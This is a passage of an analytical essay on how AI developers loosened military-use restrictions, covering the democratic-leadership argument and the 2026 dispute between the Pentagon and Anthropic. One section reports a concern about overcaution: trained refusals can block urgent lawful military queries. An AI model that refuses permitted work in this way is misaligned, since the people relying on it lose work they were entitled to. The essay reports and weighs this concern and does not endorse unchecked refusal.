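# National security and democratic leadership as reasons for loosening restrictions on AI use

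## What developers restricted, and how the restrictions were loosened

Until 2024, four leading American AI developers had rules that kept their models out of some or all military work. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, banned "military and warfare" uses, and Meta placed a similar ban on Llama, a family of models that anyone can download. Google had promised not to build AI for weapons. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, barred customers from using them to design weapons. All four loosened their rules between January 2024 and February 2025. When Google and Meta did so, they argued that democracies must lead in AI.

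A use restriction is a limit that a developer sets, in published principles, a usage policy or a contract, on what people may use its AI for. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) openly disputed such limits. Much of the argument depends on what kind of restriction a company originally had and exactly what it gave up.

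### Where developers write their restrictions

Published principles are the least binding form of restriction. In its 2018 principles, Google named applications it would not "design or deploy". It had signed no agreement with anyone to this effect, so it could revise the promise alone. As of April 2024, Google noted below the list of bans on its principles page that the list "may evolve".

The public usage policies of Anthropic and OpenAI are a poor guide to what a given agency may do, because both companies can make exceptions for particular customers. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from June 6 of that year, the company monitors how people use Claude and may throttle, suspend or terminate the access of anyone who breaks the rules. But the policy also lets Anthropic use a contract to tailor its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities"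 if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* keeps that clause. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) allow case-by-case exceptions, each limited to an approved partner, use and set of conditions.

In the last, technical layer, developers train models to decline some requests and run filters that block others. This layer may not match the written policy. Anthropic tells users that a block does not by itself mean they have violated the policy, and it offers some vetted users adjusted safeguards. Staff can also act as a safeguard. In a letter to the human-rights organization Amnesty International about its agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI (2026) described embedded employees who would help to spot emerging risks, and argued that such measures constrain misuse in ways that "go beyond contractual commitments".

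Llama is unusual because an agency can download the model and run it in its own data center, where Meta sees neither the questions nor the answers. Meta therefore has to rely almost entirely on the written license to restrict how the agency uses it.

### Why a general-purpose model raises the military question

A large language model is a program, trained on huge quantities of text, that writes prose, summarizes documents and produces computer code on request. Such models could help armed forces write code and process procurement orders, although The Intercept acknowledged in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) that nothing OpenAI offered in early 2024 could fly a drone or fire a missile. The Intercept found signs that US military personnel were already using customized versions of ChatGPT for paperwork. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency,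 which supports combat operations, had openly speculated about using ChatGPT to help its analysts.

Early defense uses of Llama varied widely. Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that the software company Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. Scale AI, a defense contractor, was adapting it for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". A ban on "military" use rules out both uses, while a ban on "weapons", read narrowly, may allow both. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that the narrow reading would be disingenuous because command and control infrastructure is part of the weapon system it directs.

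When Google dropped its list of banned AI uses in 2025, it appealed to the generality of the technology. In *Responsible AI*, the post that announced the change, Google described AI as a general-purpose technology that was becoming as pervasive as mobile phones. It also said it would consider whether a project needs custom development or only widely available tools. Google had already listed that consideration beside the bans in 2018, so the distinction between general and custom tools was not new, though the spread of AI may have made the bans harder to apply.

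### The changes in order

- June 7, 2018. Google published four kinds of application it would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. Employees had protested for months against Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing drone footage; thousands signed a petition and dozens resigned, as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*.
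- January 10, 2024. OpenAI rewrote its usage policies and removed the ban on "military and warfare". It kept a ban on developing or using weapons.
- June 2024. Anthropic announced contractual exceptions that let selected government agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis. Its other restrictions stayed.
- November 4, 2024. Meta opened Llama to US defense and national security agencies and to their contractors.
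- February 4, 2025. Google replaced its 2018 list with three broad tenets and a commitment to stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

OpenAI did not announce its change. The company's changelog entry for January 10, 2024 mentions only clearer and more service-specific guidance. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), a study of how language models behave in simulated conflicts, reproduces the earlier wording in an appendix, which lists "Weapons development" and "Military and warfare" as separate items under activity with a high risk of physical harm.

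### Three different kinds of loosening

The entries from 2024 onward record different decisions, and a company can make one without making the others, although on a quick reading they look like one steady loosening of restrictions.

A developer may permit some defense work. On the same day in 2018 that Google ruled out work on weapons, it said it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue. Anthropic made exceptions to its restrictions in 2024. *Expanding access to Claude for government* lists examples of permitted analysis, including combating human trafficking, detecting covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and providing early warning of possible military activity. Anthropic limited the exceptions to models at level 2 on its own scale of model risk, and to legally authorized work by agencies it had selected.

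Anthropic also wrote that its bans on "the design or use of weapons" remained. But the weapons clause then in force covered producing, modifying, designing, marketing and distributing weapons. It omitted using them, which the company's earlier policy had named. Separate bans on facilitating violence and on "battlefield management applications" covered some uses. The current policy covers more, with a ban on software for operating weapons, including targeting and fire control. All of these restrictions are defaults that a government contract can alter.

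Meta's exception was far wider. Llama's acceptable use policy forbade military, warfare, nuclear and espionage uses, as Mobile World Live noted. Meta kept that ban for the general public but exempted more than a dozen agencies and contractors. They included the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024). One of the uses Clegg advertised was operational planning, which is hard to describe as anything but military.

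A company can also loosen its restrictions by deleting a listed ban, which is a restriction that names a forbidden use. This doesn't commit the company to any customer or project, but employees and critics can no longer cite the ban to oppose a future deal. OpenAI gave two explanations for deleting its explicit ban on military use. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. In a later email, Felix added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security uses, and cited cybersecurity tools planned with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The two explanations are compatible, but only the second accounts for removing the word "military". OpenAI's fuller statement in Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* (2024) still ruled out weapons development and communications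 surveillance. It is uncertain how much the old ban had restrained anyone, because OpenAI declined in 2023 to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce it.

OpenAI's current usage policy, effective November 20, 2026, bars the development, procurement or use of weapons, including conventional ones. It also bars national security and intelligence uses "without our review and approval", so OpenAI can still allow them. On paper, this is a stricter default than the 2024 text, which had stopped mentioning the military. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the national security language as incorporating principles the company already had.

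Google deleted half of its 2018 list, the items on weapons and surveillance. The 2025 post keeps the test from the old ban on harmful technologies, whether benefits "substantially outweigh" risks, and the reference to international law and human rights. The result is a legality and human-rights standard, meaning a general test that replaces listed bans. Google's current *AI Principles* use softer wording, calling for "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align the work with those norms. An objection that Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer then at the security firm Trail of Bits, made to OpenAI's rewrite a year earlier also applies here: developing weapons and waging war are lawful to various extents, so a policy that stresses compliance with the law permits much that a plain ban would stop.

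The furthest step is a lawful-use clause, a contract term that lets the customer use a model for any lawful purpose. None of the published changes of 2024 and 2025 went that far. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require that vendors let it deploy their models for "any lawful use". Under Anthropic's exceptions of 2024, the developer judged which uses were acceptable, whereas a lawful-use clause makes the law the limit, as interpreted in daily practice by the customer's lawyers. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded with coercive measures that the company then fought in court.

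### What the disputed terms mean

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". The definition appears in the directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense reissued in 2023, and is quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). According to the Congressional Research Service, the definition depends on the role of the human operator and has little to do with technical sophistication, and international forums have not agreed on any definition. Weapons that meet the American definition are not new. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that the Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radars from the early 1990s,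 arguably qualifies.

A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon chooses its own targets while a person watches and can stop it, and the Pentagon counts it as autonomous. The distinction can be unclear in the field. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive does not specify whether the swarm may then hunt for individual tanks and still count as semi-autonomous.

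The directive also requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Some developers have adopted this phrase in their own rules. It does not require constant human control, or necessarily a person's approval for each strike. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment varies with the situation. The wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

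Decision support is AI that informs a human choice without making it. It might sort intelligence reports, rank possible targets or propose courses of action to a commander. Language models are much better suited to this role than to use inside a missile, and a ban on autonomous weapons does not cover it. Just Security cites the war in Iran as evidence that AI already advises on, or automates, steps before and after a weapon is fired. If officers approve a machine's suggestions faster than they can check them, the system comes closer to acting autonomously, even if it is still formally classed as decision support. CSIS would go further and treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

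Foreign intelligence is information about foreign governments, organizations and people abroad. Domestic surveillance means watching people inside a government's own country, and mass domestic surveillance means collecting or analyzing information about them on a large scale, though exact definitions differ. Foreign intelligence and domestic surveillance overlap in practice, because an agency that intercepts a foreign suspect's messages also collects the replies of anyone at home who writes back.

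Google's 2018 ban on surveillance did not distinguish between domestic and foreign surveillance, and Anthropic's general policy forbids tracking any person without consent. But the limit that Anthropic defended in 2026 and the prohibition on mass surveillance that OpenAI now cites in its policy cover only domestic surveillance, so people in other countries have to rely on other rules for protection.

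### Four positions and what divides them

Developers that loosened their rules argue that democracies must lead in AI, including for defense, so companies in democracies should supply their governments. Officials in the US government hold that elected leaders and the law should set the limits on military use, and that vendors should not add their own. Others, Anthropic most visibly, want developers to serve defense while keeping a few limits that they will not drop for any customer or price. Critics respond that talk of democracy and China conceals ordinary commercial motives.

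Some of the disagreement is factual. If a company refuses military work, its government may lose ground to China, or another supplier may do the same job. Defense revenue may be large enough to explain the policy changes, or too small to matter compared with the rest of the business. Researchers could also study whether a standard based on legality and human rights restrains a developer as much as a ban on listed uses did, and what the remaining limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance forbid. The dispute over who should decide is partly about principle, but it also raises the practical question of whether a private company can maintain a limit that a government wants removed.

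## The developers' case: democracies must lead in AI

Google briefly gave its geopolitical reasons when it dropped its bans on weapons and surveillance work in February 2025. In the company's post, Demis Hassabis, who runs its DeepMind laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". They also wrote that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security". Other technology executives had been making a similar case since 2023, often at greater length.

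None of the companies that loosened their rules published this democratic-leadership argument in full. Readers have to piece it together from corporate posts, an op-ed, essays and a book, several of which were written mainly to make another point.

### What the executives wrote

Alex Karp runs Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to defense and intelligence agencies. In his New York Times essay *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, Karp (2023) warned American engineers that their country's adversaries would go ahead with military AI whatever Silicon Valley decided.

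Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published an op-ed in The Washington Post in July 2024. Its central claim was that the world must choose between AI advanced by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian kind, and that there is "no third option" (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*). Altman proposed four policies, none of them about supplying the armed forces: better security at AI companies, far more data centers and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and international institutions to set norms.

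In October 2024, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, devoted a section of *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay about the good that AI might do, to peace and government. OpenAI (2024) set out its approach to AI and national security on October 24, the day the White House released a memorandum on the subject. Eleven days later, Nick Clegg announced that Meta was opening Llama to defense agencies. In January 2025, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, wrote *Trump Can Keep America’s AI Advantage* (2025) in The Wall Street Journal, urging the incoming administration to protect the American lead with "proactive development efforts and strong export controls".

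In October 2024 OpenAI wrote that democracies should keep the lead in AI, guided by "values like freedom, fairness, and respect for human rights". Four months later Google's executives wrote almost the same sentence, with "equality" in place of "fairness". OpenAI went on to restate its ban on using its technology to develop weapons, while Google was announcing principles that no longer included such a ban. Because the two companies expressed the same belief but made different decisions about weapons, the belief alone cannot explain either decision.

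### The argument step by step

Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. AI will shift military power.
2. Authoritarian states will use it to strengthen themselves at home and abroad.
3. The world would be less free if they led in AI than if democracies did.
4. Democracies depend on private companies for the most capable AI.
5. A developer that refuses defense work therefore weakens the democracies.
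6. So developers in democracies should supply their governments, including for defense.

Karp comes closest to asserting every step. Amodei asserts the first four and calls for close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments, but he doesn't discuss whether a company may refuse some of the work. Altman's op-ed focuses on steps 2 and 3, only hints at steps 1 and 4, and omits the last two. OpenAI's October statement and Clegg's post reach the conclusion but assume most of the premises. Google's executives endorse a version of the conclusion, but they don't name an authoritarian state or mention military power.

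Amodei has become much more specific about the military stakes. In 2024 he wrote of a coalition of democracies that would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". His 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that if AI develops as he predicts, it will become the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation. He pictures a data center with the abilities of 100 million geniuses, of whom ten million could work on military strategy and another ten million each on drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence. A country three years behind might resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. These are illustrations, and Amodei does not estimate how quickly a lead in models would become a military lead. Armies would still have to buy, test and learn to use what the models design.

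Clegg wrote, more modestly, that language models could streamline logistics, track terrorist financing and strengthen cyber defenses, and that open-source software had helped to equip the American military for decades. These points show that AI is useful to armed forces, but not that a country without the best model is in danger, which is the claim that makes the fifth step urgent.

Altman supported the second premise by citing Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race will "become the ruler of the world", and China's plan to lead the field by 2030. Both are statements of ambition. Better evidence appeared on November 1, 2024, when Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, had used a Llama model for military purposes. CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024) recounts the episode. According to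 GZERO Media, the researchers built a chatbot intended for intelligence analysis, strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. Clegg published his post three days after the Reuters report.

Altman was most specific about the third premise. In passages quoted in Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), he wrote that if authoritarian regimes took the lead, they would force American and other companies to hand over user data, find new ways to spy on their own citizens, build more advanced cyberweapons and keep the scientific and medical benefits of AI to themselves. Amodei was more pessimistic about the technology itself. He saw "no strong reason" to think that AI favors democracy or peace, and he noted that it would probably improve the propaganda and surveillance that autocrats rely on. If AI does not inherently help free societies, it matters a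 great deal which countries lead in developing it.

The comparison in step 3 holds only if the leading democracies stay democratic. Amodei himself came to stress this. In 2026 he argued that democracies should avoid uses of AI that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

The comparison also leaves out possible outcomes in which neither bloc dominates. Altman's claim that there is "no third option" is hard to reconcile with other remarks he made. In the same op-ed, he mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programs in democracies and dictatorships alike, as a possible model for governing AI. Two months earlier, he told an audience at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, that he was hopeful about China's interest in reducing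 catastrophic risks and that both sides should try hard to reach an agreement (transcript, *Shifting Geopolitics in the Age of AI*, 2024). Such agreements would not end the rivalry, but they would make the outcome depend on more than who leads.

Premise 4 is true of the industry as a whole. In their 2025 book *The Technological Republic*, Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs, argue that governments came to depend on private developers because they stopped pursuing breakthroughs on the scale of the atomic bomb and the internet, and left the next generation of technology to the private sector. But a government can depend on private developers in general without depending on any one of them. To get from premise 4 to step 5, a company has to show that its refusal would leave a gap that others would not fill soon enough, which is an empirical question.

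Only Karp states step 5 outright, warning that hesitation over military AI "will be punished". Clegg had applied similar reasoning to a different kind of restriction in March 2024, when Meta was urging the US Commerce Department not to limit the public release of AI models. If American companies held back, he said in an interview, "It's not as if that vacuum is not going to be filled by others", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says Limits on Sharing AI Technology May Dim US Influence* (2024). He worried that foreign models would become the global norm, and repeated the concern in November, when he wrote that a worldwide open-source standard for AI would probably emerge "whether the United States engages or not". A bank, or a manufacturer in Brazil or Indonesia, helps to establish such a standard by building on Llama. It is much less clear that the US Army has to use Llama for this to happen.

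### Whose leadership?

Most of these texts switch freely between "democracies" and "the United States". At Brookings, Altman said OpenAI was clearly on the side of the US and its allies, though he admitted the company debated how to reconcile this with its aim of benefiting all of humanity, including people living under governments it disagrees with. He favored an American-led coalition that was "fairly broadly inclusive", since the rest of the world would resent a rule that only Americans could build data centers. OpenAI was blunter in an undated paper on OpenAI for Countries, its program for foreign governments. One of the program's three principles is to build an international coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI".

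A European government could accept all six steps and still want a European supplier. Helsing, a German company founded in 2021 to make AI for armed forces, presents its work as protecting democracies. In early 2025 it announced a defense partnership with Mistral, the French developer of language models. Helsing has never had a ban on military use. Companies like it use the argument to explain why they exist, rather than to justify a change of policy as Google and Meta did.

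### Consequences, duty and influence

Under the six steps, developers should supply democracies because of what would happen to the balance of power if they didn't. Amodei developed this version of the argument furthest. In his "entente strategy", democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, build larger systems quickly and deny their adversaries chips and the equipment to make them. They would use AI for military strength and offer its benefits to countries that joined them. He hoped that eventually even their worst adversaries would be better off giving up the competition. He presented all this as his "current guess".

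Amodei also thinks that a clear lead is safer than a close race. If the United States and China were about even, he told Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk, it would be rational for both to keep advancing the technology, and nothing would stop them. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, replied to the entente strategy in *The Hopium Wars*. He warned that in a race between the two countries to build AI that matches the full range of human abilities, "the only winners will be machines". The two men disagree about whether the winning side could control what it had built. If Tegmark is right, step 3 compares two outcomes that would both be disastrous.

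Amodei's strategy requires more than sales to the military. He credits American export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment with much of the country's lead. When Tarun Chhabra, who handles national security policy at Anthropic, testified to the Senate in December 2025, the one point he wanted senators to remember was about access to advanced chips (Chhabra, 2025). Export controls work the same way whether or not an American developer sells to the Pentagon. The strategy's military side does need someone to build the systems, but Amodei's 2024 essay doesn't specify which companies should do so or on what terms.

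Karp and Zamiska rely much more on civic duty. They write that Silicon Valley's engineers have an "affirmative obligation" to take part in the nation's defense because the state made the industry's rise possible. They cite the valley's early defense work. Fairchild, whose semiconductor division was one of the valley's founding businesses, built reconnaissance equipment for CIA satellites from the late 1950s. For a time after the Second World War, Santa Clara County produced all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles. Later founders, they say, forgot this debt and put their talent into advertising, photo-sharing and food delivery while still enjoying American military protection. In April 2026 Palantir condensed the book into a 22-point manifesto, which also discussed bringing back the draft. The post drew 32 million views on X, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026).

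A civic duty doesn't disappear when someone else is willing to do the work, just as a citizen can't skip jury service because other jurors are available. The civic-duty version of the argument is therefore less vulnerable to evidence about substitution, in which another supplier replaces one that refuses. Clegg drew on the same idea when he wrote that Meta owed much of its success to American enterprise and democratic values and wanted to "play its part".

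But a company could repay a debt to the country in many ways, such as by paying taxes, defending hospitals from hackers or writing logistics software. Karp and Zamiska go further and call for "AI weaponry", by which they mean drone swarms and robots. Their reason is a prediction that such weapons will dominate future battlefields. Karp's position is also unusual because Palantir's products already help its customers select targets. In 2023 he acknowledged that the company "has a stake in this debate" and called its interests and the country's "fundamentally aligned". His disclosure is candid, but it doesn't establish that those interests are aligned.

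OpenAI offered a third reason, influence. In October 2024 it wrote that the US government and companies like itself had a chance to lead in "setting norms" for the safe use of AI in national security, and that it wanted to help write them. For its own dealings, it said its product policy and national security teams would review each proposed use against the company's policies and a set of values that included safety and accountability. Its examples were mild: helping DARPA with cyber defense, cutting paperwork at the US Agency for International Development, and scientific work with the national laboratories.

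The chance to influence how armed forces use AI would be a reason to do defense work even if China had no AI industry, since any armed force that uses language models can use them badly. Of the developers' arguments, this is also the hardest to reconcile with removing restrictions. A supplier can influence how a customer uses its product because it can write conditions into the contract, refuse particular projects or leave. If it gives up its conditions to get the work, it has to rely on persuasion. OpenAI avoided this problem in its statement by offering to supply the government while keeping the ban on weapons development.

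### From defense work to deleted bans

If all six steps are correct, they support much defense work, such as protecting networks, translating intercepted messages, planning supply routes and analyzing foreign intelligence. They do not show that a developer must delete a listed ban on weapons or surveillance. Anthropic and OpenAI both took on national security work in 2024 while keeping their bans on weapons development.

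Google's executives did not explain why democratic leadership in AI justified deleting the promises on weapons and surveillance. The words "weapons" and "surveillance" do not appear in their post. Hassabis and Manyika wrote about global competition, stated their belief in democratic leadership and introduced the new principles "with that backdrop". Journalists made the connection. Nusca (2025), in *Google’s AI views evolve in an ‘increasingly complex geopolitical landscape’*, reported the deleted promises together with the passage on democracies. The argument justifies the deletion only with a further premise, and several are possible.

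The reason closest to the company's own words is dual use, meaning that the same technology serves civilian and military purposes, often without the developer knowing which. On this view, a ban on weapons work either blocks much harmless activity or means very little. The argument has some force, particularly against a blanket ban on "military" use like OpenAI's before 2024. But Google has said since 2018 that it weighs whether a project needs custom development. If it can tell such projects apart, it could have let the military buy its ordinary products and still refused to develop custom software for weapons. Dual use therefore supports narrowing a ban much more than it supports removing one.

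Another candidate is the difficulty of separating offense from defense. At the Brookings event, the defense scholar Michael O'Hanlon put several cases to Altman. In one, North Korea fires rockets and artillery at Seoul, and a swarm of AI-controlled quadcopters shoots the shells down because people couldn't react in time. O'Hanlon saw nothing wrong with that. He then imagined North Korea sending 100 piloted aircraft and the swarm destroying them, which would mean software killing 100 people in an operation that was still defensive.

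Altman agreed that hardly anyone objects to intercepting missiles and that the aircraft case is much harder. He asked how sure the system would have to be that an attack was under way, and how many people would die. He said, "I hope this is never an OpenAI decision", and added that if it were, he would call experts from the defense industry.

The exchange shows a weakness in a flat ban on weapons. A drone that destroys incoming shells is a weapon, so the ban forbids a use that Altman had never heard anyone oppose. A developer could fix this by exempting systems that attack only unmanned projectiles. Whatever Altman hoped, OpenAI had already decided the matter, because its usage policy in May 2024 prohibited using its models to develop any weapons, including defensive ones.

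Deterrence connects the argument to the deletion most directly. If AI decides the military balance mainly through weapons, a developer that supplies everything except weapons is withholding the part that matters most. Karp argued this openly. He quoted the game theorist Thomas Schelling, who wrote during the Vietnam era that "the power to hurt is bargaining power", and concluded that free societies need a credible threat of force, which software will provide in this century. Amodei's appeal to "military superiority" suggests the same conclusion. By 2026 he was calling on democracies to make enough AI-powered drones for their common defense, and he saw a legitimate case for using fully autonomous weapons against foreign aggressors such as Russia in Ukraine.

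This premise justifies building weapons, provided the developer's contribution makes a difference and the competition doesn't leave both sides worse off, but it doesn't justify having no limits. In the same essay in which he called for AI weapons, Karp asked for technical barriers and regulation to control how AI programs connect themselves to power grids, air traffic control and defense networks, so that "the machine remains subordinate to its creator".

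Llama's license banned military use, but the Chinese researchers used the model for military purposes anyway. Meta told Reuters that they had broken its terms, and dismissed the role of a single "outdated" model as irrelevant given China's own efforts in AI. A written ban on a model that anyone can download mostly restrains people who care about licenses. These include the Pentagon's lawyers but probably not the People's Liberation Army, so the ban may have put the American side at a disadvantage. Meta could have made this argument, but Clegg's post didn't mention the episode, understandably, because some members of Congress were citing it as a reason to stop American companies from releasing such models at all. The argument wasn't available to Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, whose most capable models run on servers where the company, or a partner it has chosen, can cut off a user.

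Companies might also argue that fixed lists become outdated. Google stressed how far AI had spread since 2018. Amodei has made a similar complaint about Anthropic's voluntary safety rules. He wrote that under a rigid list, requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the effort, while the list omits some of the largest risks. This is a sensible reason to revise a list occasionally. But a company that deletes an item should still be able to explain what has changed about it, and the spread of AI is not in itself a reason for Google to build weapons.

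Surveillance is harder to justify than weapons with any of these arguments. Much of Altman's case against an authoritarian lead was that such regimes would use AI to spy on their citizens, and Amodei listed surveillance among the autocrat's main tools. Google's old ban also covered only surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, so it already allowed much ordinary intelligence work. To defend deleting the ban on grounds of democratic leadership, Google would have had to argue either that democracies must sometimes break those norms to keep up or that the norms were too vague to apply, but Hassabis and Manyika made neither argument.

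Clegg also wrote that it is "the responsibility of countries leveraging AI for national security" to use it ethically and in line with international law, and he pointed to a declaration on military AI that the United States and many of its allies had endorsed. If that responsibility belongs to governments alone, a developer does not need its own bans on what a government does. This would justify deleting the bans on both weapons and surveillance, even if China were far behind. The argument is about who should decide how a democracy uses force, rather than who leads in AI, and the US government has pressed it much harder than any developer.

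## The government's case: elected officials should set the limits

The US government and its supporters hold that a company may choose whether to sell AI to the armed forces, but that elected officials, acting within the law, decide how the armed forces use it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this a purchasing rule in January 2026.

### The memorandum of January 9, 2026

Hegseth's six-page AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026) is mostly about speed. He wanted an "AI-first" military and named seven projects to lead the effort, with monthly progress reports. One develops AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another aims to turn intelligence into weapons within hours. A third, GenAI.mil, gives three million civilian and military staff access to leading American models at every classification level.

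The plan depends on commercial developers. Hegseth wanted their latest models in use within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. He also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that would meet monthly and could waive requirements not set by statute. He wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", presumably meaning models that don't reliably do what people intend.

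In a single paragraph on "Responsible AI", under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth rejected models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and gave the Pentagon's AI office 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity. He also required models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He ordered the under secretary for acquisition to add standard "any lawful use" language to any Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days, a deadline that passed on July 8, 2026.

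The word "any" suggests that Hegseth meant existing contracts as well as new ones. He did not say what should happen if a vendor refused, or who would settle disagreements about what is lawful. The law firm Holland & Knight warned contractors in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) that the order would create tension with ordinary acceptable-use policies, and that the Pentagon might start to choose suppliers partly by their willingness to support lawful uses without restriction.

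The memorandum does not mention voters, and it mentions Congress only once, as a source of money. Hegseth justified the lawful-use clause by citing the need for speed and military advantage. The fullest statements of the democratic accountability argument came later, from the government's allies in its dispute with Anthropic.

### Why the government wants the last word

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by veterans of Donald Trump's first administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, one of the courts that heard the dispute. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) argued that "those most accountable to the American people" should define the terms of war, rather than profit-seeking corporations.

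Americans can vote a president out, and Congress can withhold money from a war or impeach a defense secretary. In December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Reagan Institute Poll Finds Americans' Confidence in Military Falls to 41 Percent* (2026), Senate Democrats were proposing restrictions on funding for the Iran war, and Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker of the House, had called for Hegseth's impeachment. Voters cannot remove Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The argument requires only that officials be more accountable than a chief executive. Amodei accepts much of this argument. According to DW, he said during the dispute that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

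AFPI also argues, according to Thayer's summary of its brief, that a vendor's ability to withhold, alter or attach conditions to a critical technology can endanger an operation even if the vendor intends no sabotage. For example, a headquarters might use a model to sort reports of enemy positions, and the vendor might decide during the fighting that this has become targeting, which its terms forbid. Anthropic's public policy allows the company to throttle or suspend customers who break its rules.

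Neither of AFPI's statements gives an example of a vendor cutting off a military unit during an operation. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, a University of Oxford commentary, Brianna Rosen writes that reports suggested the Pentagon was still relying extensively on Claude in the war with Iran while it was breaking with Anthropic. A contract could reduce the danger by defining in advance what counts as a breach and ruling out suspension without notice. In his own memorandum, Hegseth told program managers to build systems whose components they can replace quickly, which would also limit the damage if a vendor withdrew.

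Refusals that developers train into a model are harder to plan for than written bans. A lawyer can read a ban before an operation, but an officer may discover a trained refusal only when asking an urgent question, which the model might have answered if it had been worded slightly differently. This seems a reasonable complaint from anyone who has to rely on the system in combat. A lawful-use clause alone does not fix the problem, because it changes what the customer may do, and the developer still has to retrain the model or adjust its filters. A model that misunderstands instructions is also unpredictable, and Hegseth was prepared to tolerate some of that unpredictability for the sake of speed.

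His insistence on standard wording also implies that all vendors should sell on equal terms. If every developer writes its own limits, staff who switch models have to check which rules apply. A common clause would let companies compete on the quality of their products. But the terms soon diverged. OpenAI accepted language permitting "any lawful purposes", but Rosen notes that it reportedly also negotiated restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and on directing fully autonomous weapons. It reportedly secured cloud-only deployment and a place for its own cleared engineers inside the Pentagon as well. The parties have not released the contract, so it is hard to tell how equal the terms are.

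### The developers' argument turned against them

The government's case draws much of its strength from what the developers wrote about democratic leadership. One reason to prefer a democracy is that its citizens choose the people who command its armed forces. If a developer trusts that system enough to want it to win, it is fair to ask why the developer doesn't trust it to choose among lawful uses of AI.

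The developers' premise about dependence makes their position harder to defend. If democracies must rely on private companies for the most capable AI, one company's rule about weapons or surveillance can amount to national policy. Leigh Ann O'Neill (2026) made this point in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, arguing that Anthropic sells itself as indispensable to the country's future and then claims a right to decide when the country may use the technology in its own defense. A developer who argues that refusing all defense work weakens democracies also cannot easily claim that refusing some of it does no harm.

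Amodei answered that in "a narrow set of cases" AI can undermine democratic values instead of defending them. Mass surveillance is the obvious example. A lawful program could still make the country that ran it less free, and by the developers' own reasoning that country's lead over China would then be worth less. This is a good defense of a limit on domestic surveillance, but a much weaker defense of a limit on autonomous weapons aimed at a foreign army, which needs a separate justification.

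### Can the Pentagon just buy from someone else?

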